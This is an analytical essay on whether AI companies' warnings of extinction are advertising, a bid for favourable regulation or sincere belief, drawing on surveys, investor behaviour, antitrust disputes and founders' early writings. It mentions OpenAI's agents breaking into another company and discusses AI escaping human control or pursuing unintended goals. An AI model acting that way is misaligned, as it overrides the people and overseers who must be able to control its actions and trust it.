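Seymour also thinks the belief is confused. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Researchers describe its behavior as if it had goals because that helps them predict what it will do, and then they start to treat the imaginary goals as real causes. His complaint about loose language is fair, but a thermostat can control the heating without an inner life, and OpenAI's agents didn't need one to break into another company.

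Serazio's version makes the fewest assumptions. He argues that companies worth this much have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful to justify their price to investors, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. A warning can therefore be "*both* alarmist and advertising". His argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, so proof that Amodei is sincerely worried would not refute it. But he also claims that warnings help AI companies sell, and that could be wrong.

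### Doom trolling

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a moral case against the warnings in June 2026, in a *New York Times* essay and a companion post. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a handsome report, with an animated graphic, about its fear that F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames. Ford concludes that this would be bad but that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport thought Anthropic had just done the same in "When AI builds itself", a report on the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves beyond human control. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling".

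He argues that the companies' behavior is indefensible whether or not they believe their warnings. If they believe that their products might destroy the economy or the species, he says, they must stop at once and use everything they have to make the other laboratories stop too. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few stockholders.

The dilemma leaves out a belief that Samuel Marks described, that less responsible developers would build the technology first if a company quit. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy gave roughly this answer in 2023 to critics who said that Musk was voicing fear to raise sales. They thought commercial pressure made the race very hard to stop but that speaking up was still worthwhile. Newport told a television interviewer that no principle of product safety allows a company to sell something harmful because another country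 will sell it anyway. This is a good argument that a frightened company ought to stop, but failing to stop doesn't prove that the company isn't frightened, because people often do things that their own beliefs condemn.

Newport's remedy is for AI companies to act like ordinary businesses, which explain the benefits of their products, justify the costs and "affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage". This is sensible if the danger is imaginary, but if it is real, he is asking them to reassure the public about a product that could kill people, as the cigarette companies did. The remedy therefore depends on his technical opinion that language models are nowhere near superintelligence, and a reader who doesn't share that opinion has little reason to want the warnings to stop.

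Newport doesn't hold the strong version himself, or at least not consistently. In *Doom Trolling* (2026), his television interview with Amanpour and Company, he listed several things companies might gain from frightening people, then said the best explanation was that this is just how people in Silicon Valley talk. He called it "quasi-religious" and "not some grand game of 4D chess". By September he was more definite, writing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that conversations with sources close to the companies had persuaded him that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behavior. He still allowed that a planned stock-market listing might have pushed OpenAI to run reckless tests. But if most of these people are believers, the main charge against them is recklessness rather than cynicism.

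### What investors did

It is easier to study whether fear attracts investors than whether executives feel it. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the prospect of an AI apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". Anthropic then included that prospect in its draft prospectus, the document a company must give to potential investors, which devoted 80 pages to risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) ranked these risks among the most extreme in the history of such filings. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares anyway, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day.

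The prospectus is poor evidence that the warnings are advertising. As Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out, securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's leaders had spent years talking about extinction, so the company could hardly leave it out. The sale does show that such a warning, even in a document this formal, didn't frighten investors away.

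An investor could believe that AI might kill everyone and still buy shares in an AI company. If AI did kill everyone, those shares would be worthless, but so would shares in a soap manufacturer, and the investor would be dead either way. The investor can profit only if humanity survives, and in that case the warning is a reason to think the AI company will own something very powerful. This argument applies only to extinction. A lesser disaster, a huge lawsuit or a ban on new models would hurt the AI company but not the soap manufacturer.

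So investors tolerate the warnings, but it is much harder to show that they pay extra for them. Anthropic raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by September it was seeking $2 trillion, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Its leaders issued warnings throughout, but there is no otherwise identical company that stayed silent to compare it with. Randall also reported that Altman called a stock-market listing for OpenAI "ill-advised" the same week he was sounding the alarm, which fits poorly with the claim that he was frightening people in order to sell them shares.

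### Customers and recruits

Fear seems to work much less well on the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published earlier in 2026, said that talk of danger helped raise money but scared consumers. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, making it less popular than ICE, the U.S. immigration enforcement agency. Several AI chief executives said privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought fundraising and ego were among the reasons for the gloomy talk.

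The warnings did not cause all of this unpopularity. Until Coxon resigned, much of the backlash was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). Still, executives would not have been so nervous if they had thought fear was winning them customers.

The companies' paid advertising is more revealing, because they evidently don't think talk of extinction will sell AI to families. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Other AI commercials he mentions show people using AI to organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. Serazio could plausibly answer that the cheerful commercials are for consumers and the frightening interviews are for investors, but that would narrow his theory. Fear would then be a pitch to perhaps a few thousand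 people with a great deal of money, although consumers would hear it too.

By mid-2026, companies showed signs of regarding some kinds of fear as a liability. Newport noticed that AI leaders spent the autumn and winter predicting the end of office jobs, then backed away from those predictions in the spring, around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about going public. Altman said he was glad to have been wrong about jobs. Amodei, in Newport's paraphrase, said he had meant that AI would automate parts of jobs, not whole ones. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) goes further, crediting Newport with a report that investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. This claim deserves little weight because it is a second-hand account of unnamed people on a content-marketing site.

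The softening of warnings about jobs fits the idea that executives adjust their message to suit a share sale, but it doesn't fit the theory that the warnings are advertising. The claim that software can do the work of half a company's staff frightens office workers but is very attractive to the employer who pays them. The claim that the software may escape and kill people attracts neither group. Newport says the companies toned down the warnings about jobs and then "leaned hard" into superintelligence and loss of control, a sequence he found "pretty erratic".

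In August Amodei rejected advice to repair Anthropic's image with cheerful marketing. He wrote that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not win back the public's trust, because most people now hear promises to cure cancer as deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The passage doesn't establish that he was sincere, since a clever marketer would say the same about an audience tired of marketing. Either way, he was describing an industry that had lost the public's trust, and he didn't write as though the warnings had been good for business.

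The evidence that the warnings help companies hire is mostly opinion. Newport thinks apocalyptic talk is so common among San Francisco's engineers that companies can recruit them by talking the same way, but he offers no figures. He may well be right, since people who believe AI will decide humanity's future have a strong reason to work where it is being built. But if a company disappoints such employees, one may resign and say why in public, as Coxon did at Anthropic.

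### Why Ford doesn't do it

The obvious objection to this theory is that other industries don't sell products by calling them lethal. Airlines, for example, don't promote flights by talking about crashes. Newport's story about the burning trucks is funny because no carmaker would behave that way.

Naureckas (2026) wrote *The AI Mythos* for the media-criticism group FAIR after Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos as too dangerous for the public. He grants that scaremongering about one's own product may seem a strange tactic, but his subtitle presents it as a sales pitch: if we can destroy the world, "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund".

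The comparison with Ford fails in one respect. Buyers already know what a truck can do, so a warning that it may catch fire tells them nothing good about it. Much of an AI company's value lies in products that don't exist yet and that outsiders can't inspect, so a warning about them gives outsiders some information about how capable they will be. Danger also helps sell a product when the customer controls or enjoys it, as with motorcycles and hard liquor. Arms manufacturers boast about how deadly their missiles are, though the danger is to people other than the buyer.

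The objection remains strong on that last condition. Arms manufacturers don't tell buyers that their missiles may turn around in flight. A company that only wanted to seem powerful for commercial benefit could talk about hackers and bioweapons, promise that its safeguards would protect customers, and never mention losing control of its AI. Anthropic's leaders often talk about losing control. Advertising could explain why a company tolerates such talk if investors don't mind it, but it is a poor explanation of why anyone starts it.

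### What would refute the functional version

Since the functional version is about effects, researchers could test it without knowing anyone's motives. They could give several hundred corporate buyers the same description of an AI product, add a warning about extinction from its maker's chief executive to half of the copies, and ask what each buyer would pay. They could do the same with fund managers and a summary of a company's accounts, or with engineers and a job advertisement. Warnings about misuse and warnings about loss of control would be worth testing separately, since only warnings about misuse describe something a customer might want. If the warnings didn't raise offers or attract better applicants, Serazio would be wrong.

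Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, economists can run another test by watching how its share price moves when an insider says something alarming at a time the company didn't choose. Coxon did this two months too early to be included. Economists would have to compare Anthropic's shares with the rest of the market, because a frightening resignation might also move the shares of Nvidia and Google's parent company. If Anthropic's price reliably fell after such warnings, the fear they caused would be costing it money among investors, the one audience that has so far seemed not to mind.

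## The view that the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

Customers don't want a product that its maker might lose control of, but a warning of that danger may persuade lawmakers to let only a few trusted companies build AI. According to critics, the company giving the warning expects to be one of them. They call this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to serve their own interests.

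The classic version of this idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A company can benefit from rules that cost it money if they cost its competitors more.

### How a rule can protect the company it restrains

The simplest way a safety law could favour large AI developers is through the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose the law requires tests, audits and legal work that cost every developer $30 million a year, whatever its size. A large developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance. A small one with $60 million would spend half, and would probably close or sell itself. If the loss of small competitors brought the large developer more than $30 million a year in extra profit, the law would leave it better off.

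An exemption changes the result. If the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the small developer pays nothing and gains an advantage over the large one. But a third developer that grew from $450 million to $550 million would then owe more than 5% of its revenue, just as it became big enough to threaten the leading developers.

The example also assumes that the law only creates paperwork. If officials delayed the large developer's new model by a month, and the delay cost the company a tenth of that month's revenue, it would lose $250 million, more than eight times its yearly compliance bill. Large companies can afford the paperwork, but a regulator with the power to stop a release could do them serious harm.

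Licenses protect existing companies more directly, because a newcomer needs the government's permission before it can compete. New York capped the number of taxi medallions for decades, and by 2014 the right to run a single cab sold for about $1 million.

Limits on open models would remove free competitors to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. OpenAI and Anthropic can't charge much for a model if a free one is nearly as good. There is also a real safety argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can recall them and users can strip out the safeguards. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that supports these limits is trying to weaken competitors or prevent harm.

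Finally, AI companies could benefit from an exemption from competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. With an exemption, they could agree to slow down together, which would also let them spend less on competing with each other and sell their existing models for longer.

### From a license to a cartel

Critics' best evidence is Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He said he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He also suggested safety tests and independent audits. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman himself would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. But Altman also told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source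 projects, which he had no need to say if his company wanted to crush its competitors.

Andreessen published his essay three weeks later. He took the comparison between Baptists and bootleggers, which the economist Bruce Yandle had devised forty years earlier, and concluded that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain banks that were "too big to fail". He blamed the law for the same banks being much larger by 2023, although some of their growth came from mergers during the crisis, before the law was passed.

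That October, Ng's main complaint was that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. He called the idea of licensing AI "colossally dumb". LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, and predicted that if they succeeded a small number of companies would control AI. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, LeCun told a worried U.S. senator that people were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that open models would be "regulated out of existence".

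In October 2025, an Anthropic co-founder published an essay about his fear of AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei, the company's chief executive, pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported put its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

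Sacks had a stronger argument about open models. In July 2026, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said that treating Chinese open models as stolen goods would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He gave the example of Cursor, an American coding start-up that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Anthropic also sells coding tools, so it would gain if Cursor lost access to cheap models, though this doesn't show that the allegation of theft was false.

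By September, Sacks was no longer the czar but still advised Trump. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

### Slowing down without permission

Sacks made a better argument the day after Amodei's September essay. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that he told both companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He reasoned that because they were the frontier, the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue over faulty products.

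He had a point, since no law obliges a company to train its next model. In November, for example, Anthropic delayed pretraining for at least six weeks without asking anyone. If a company says it will act to prevent a catastrophe only after it gets a legal favor, people will suspect that it is bargaining.

The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone gets overtaken. Suppose it leads by two months and stops work for three. Its nearest rival catches up after two months and is a month ahead when the company restarts. The pause gains the world two months but leaves the most powerful model with a developer that saw no reason to stop. Amodei used this reasoning in November when he wrote that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

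A joint slowdown would solve this problem, but it might be illegal. Sacks was therefore telling the companies to agree while opposing the waiver that would make an agreement clearly lawful. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs allege that paying subscribers were harmed, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

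Felstead (2025) raised the legal problem before Amodei did, arguing in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefit is clear. In June 2026 he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. But the companies may be asking for more than they need. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

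The AI giants sought a broad antitrust exemption from Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because a company that really wanted the whole industry to slow down might ask for any legal means of doing it. Still, the exemption worried people with very different politics. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, called it "a ruse". Three weeks earlier, the conservative Patriot Post had taken up Sacks's line about a cartel. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the AI giants wanted "cartel-like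 policy", according to Information Age.

Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks a cartel won't form, because technology executives are too competitive and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doesn't want to join one. If she is right, an exemption is less worrying, but Sacks's voluntary slowdown is also less likely to work, because Meta would not slow down.

A more basic problem with Sacks's faith in product liability is that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but says it is not enough.

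### Who would gain from Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that the slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. Critics can point to this as an open statement of what Anthropic stood to gain, the chance to slow down and stay in front. But a leading company that sincerely feared the technology and expected rivals to overtake it would want the same thing.

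In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This answers the complaint that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for lighter burdens on smaller companies. Companies just below the frontier, like the third developer in the example above, are the ones with reason to fear the rules.

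A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so it would have less to change than a rival that doesn't. The advantage is small, though, because a report costs little compared with the billions of dollars a developer spends on computing.

Under mandatory testing, government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine each frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use. When Amodei asked for such testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic would gain if its models passed tests that its rivals' models failed, which it may well expect. But it would also give a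 veto over its main products to a government whose president calls the danger a hoax and whose advisers accuse the company of fearmongering. That risk makes mandatory testing an unlikely first choice for a company seeking an easy advantage.

A law on embedded evaluators would require all frontier companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic has already let them in, so the law would require nothing more of it but would burden other companies. Anthropic would gain little over OpenAI, however, because Altman promised within hours to match its commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

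**A speed limit** would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If every company waits equally long, they stay in roughly the same order, which helps a leader that fears being overtaken and hurts one that expects to pull away. Parekh points out that Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic imposed only 14 days on itself. The difference is consistent with Amodei's argument that a company can't slow down much alone, but equally with the suspicion that Anthropic will make real sacrifices only if its competitors have to make them too.

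A pacing law would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The company furthest ahead would reach each threshold first and have to stop there while others caught up. This looks bad for Anthropic, unless lawmakers defined "safety" in terms of the work its researchers do best.

Anthropic's interest is most obvious in the measures Amodei sought alongside the five principles. He asked for stronger controls on chip exports to China, a block on China's remote use of data centers, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Serious national security arguments support all three measures, which would also weaken the Chinese developers whose open models compete with Anthropic's on price.

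Two other parts of the plan are evidence against regulatory capture. Companies that want to escape regulation usually ask for a single federal law that overrides state laws, but Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further. He also wrote that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Sacks had accused the companies in September of wanting an approval process in place of liability. This plan kept liability in full, but Sacks still called it regulatory capture.

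Investors didn't seem to see the plan as a threat. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. Those who suspect regulatory capture could argue that investors expected the plan to protect Anthropic from competitors. But the shares had fallen below their offer price only the week before, so one morning's rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the plan.

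### Would a plot make sense?

Scott Alexander says a plot to win favourable regulation through such warnings would be "incredibly dumb". His objection has considerable merit, because a company that frightens lawmakers can't choose what they do next, and they may ban its product instead of its competitors'. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Sanders promised a bill to pause AI. Companies in other industries have won protection through technical standards and licensing boards, without warning of catastrophe.

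If Amodei wanted favourable regulation, his choice of government was also strange. He spent the autumn of 2026 asking for regulation from an administration that was openly hostile to it. He might have been waiting for January, when the Democrats take control of Congress, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

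OpenAI's behavior is also hard to explain as a long-term plan to shut out competitors. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. If licensing was part of such a plan, he dropped it when OpenAI had far more to protect than in 2023.

Alexander's argument is a good one against the idea of a deliberate plot, but companies can capture regulation without one. Executives who honestly fear AI still have to choose among many possible safety rules, and they will tend to think of the ones their own company can accept. They also know more about the technology than the officials who write the law, so the officials will often take their advice and write rules that favor the company, even though nobody has lied.

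The people who accuse Anthropic of self-interest also have financial interests in AI. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups that strict rules could hurt. Ng also invests in AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta when it was giving away its models and now, as Alexander notes, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. Yandle's comparison applies just as well to a campaign against regulation, with sincere believers in free markets as the Baptists and investors as the bootleggers, but it doesn't show whether the regulation is a good idea.

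### Why a sincere company should still not write the rules

Dave Karpf's and Timothy Noah's criticisms don't depend on the warnings being a plot to win favourable regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but complains that Amodei only ever asks for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making everyone else adopt the tests it already runs. Karpf would rather see regulators use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm.

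Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Even in September, Amodei called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Karpf's objection to the evaluators is much stronger. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, who can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work in the same office for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for a job there, and is unlikely to make enemies first. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, Karpf expects the money to come from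 the same people who fund Anthropic. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

A law would fix only part of this problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a framework that Anthropic published earlier in 2026 would have made developers hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. But being paid by the developer is itself a financial tie. The framework did include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. Most of Karpf's objection would disappear if a public body also paid the evaluators from a tax on developers and barred them from taking jobs at those companies for a few years.

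## The view that the warnings are sincere

Alexander has two stronger arguments for sincerity than his claim that a plot to win favourable regulation would be stupid. Many AI researchers with no company to promote are also worried, and the people who now run AI companies were worried before they ran them. If he is right, the executives believe their own warnings, though they could still be mistaken.

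### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander relies on a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. The survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers people who had published at top AI venues, most of them academics by Alexander's account. He reports that more than half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey also found that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

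Grace's team had asked nearly the same questions in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team invited about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and offered them about $50 each. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% (2,778 people) took part.

The team then randomly split the respondents into three groups. The first estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The second estimated the chance of this happening within 100 years, and the median was also 5%. The third estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the median was 10%.

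These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. Wording had a far larger effect in an experiment cited by AI Impacts, in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts says it knows of only one such result. Even so, the 5% figure is not a measurement of the danger.

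Alexander needs only the weaker claim that many researchers outside the companies take the danger seriously. The main reason to doubt that claim is that worried people may be more likely to answer surveys about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of an audience at Harvard, suggests how much self-selection can affect survey results. People who came to the event gave an average estimate of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among Grace's researchers, although the questions were worded slightly differently and asked at different times.

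When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%, so committed activists can't have produced that figure. Researchers in industry and in universities also had medians of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's point better than anything he quotes. But a guess from someone who has hardly considered a question isn't worth much as a forecast. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Studying the subject may make people worry, or worried people may choose to study it.

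Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read them and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions left out how AI could kill everyone. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had taken money from funders who worry about existential risk.

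Researchers appear much calmer in a survey with different wording. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, another 4% named alignment and control, and about 11% named malicious use. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey; about 4% of those invited gave usable answers.

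The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction, perhaps decades away, may still worry most about fraud happening now. Grace's question elicits concerns that people hold but seldom think about, while the open question elicits what they are already thinking about. Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers consider the danger real but few of them share Coxon's alarm.

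In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks and rated the severity of those in their own areas. For 18 of the risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and about 17% for AI that pursues unintended goals.

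In these estimates, which resemble the companies' warnings, "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina caused) or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Some of the panel may also have had ties to the industry. The study is good evidence that experts outside the AI companies expect serious harm, but not that they expect extinction.

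Hinton and Bengio are the best-known scientists who worry about AI risk. Alexander calls both unaffiliated, though this fits Hinton slightly less well. He had worked for Google for ten years and had only just left when he began giving warnings. In 2024 Hinton said his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% because other experts disagreed. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has put it at about 20%. Alexander writes that Bengio "regretted his life's work", but that is closer to what Hinton told the *New York Times*. Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Neither man depended on alarming people for his income. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same research, disagrees and thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction.

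### What the founders said first

In October 2013, Amodei, then a biology researcher at Stanford, debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. They were discussing the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's nonprofit, which by then worked on that danger. The published record of the conversation is 62 pages long. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology.

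By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. Alexander points out that Amodei already feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. Amodei asks for much the same thing in his essays of autumn 2026.

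Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired as a policy adviser that year. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman might remember the dispute differently, but if Hedley's account is accurate, an executive who wanted to raise money in 2017 thought that talk of catastrophe did not help.

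Altman's early statements are slightly weaker evidence of sincerity because, although he had no AI laboratory at the time, he was proposing one to Musk within three months. His line about the "greatest threat" to humanity comes from a February 2015 blog post. Soon afterwards he published a second post asking governments to regulate superhuman AI, and thanked Amodei for reading drafts.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, raised the danger earlier than either of them. In his 2008 doctoral thesis he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up with nothing to sell, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". When asked for the chance of extinction from badly made AI, he said it might be 5% or 50% and that nobody had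 a good estimate.

Some AI executives began warning about the risks years before their products existed, and Legg began before his company did. This is strong evidence against the idea that they made up the fear to market their products.

### Money given up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although according to Alexander this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He seems to have kept the shares, because OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists exposed it, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused.

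Economists call an act like this a costly signal, meaning that it would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief it expresses. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Someone who expects that has less use for retirement savings than someone who doesn't, so the refusal is easier to explain if he meant what he said. Coxon's decision to leave two months before his Anthropic shares vested is similar evidence.

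Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit. Alexander quotes him as seeing a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, but Christiano has explained that "doom" here covers many ways of permanently ruining humanity's future. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that when he backed Coxon in September 2026, he was referring to the risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

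These people's sacrifices are evidence of their own sincerity, but not much evidence of the sincerity of the executives who stayed. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, though he had investments in other companies that did business with it. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, greed is a weaker explanation for what they say. But they would still control an enormously powerful company, which some people want more than money.

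### The emails in Musk's lawsuit

Private messages are the most direct evidence of what someone believes, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public. Musk alleged that Altman had exploited his fear of AI to win his support for a charity that later became a business. His lawyers therefore had a strong reason to look for a message in which Altman or a colleague admitted to only pretending to share that fear. None of the widely reported messages contains such an admission.

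Several emails between OpenAI's founders express fear of AI. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" for their laboratory. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever responded to a blog post by Scott Alexander that asked whether OpenAI should publish its work. Sutskever accepted that if AI suddenly became much more capable, open publication could help an unscrupulous person build a dangerous version. He thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to that point but was right to share everything for now, partly because doing so helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

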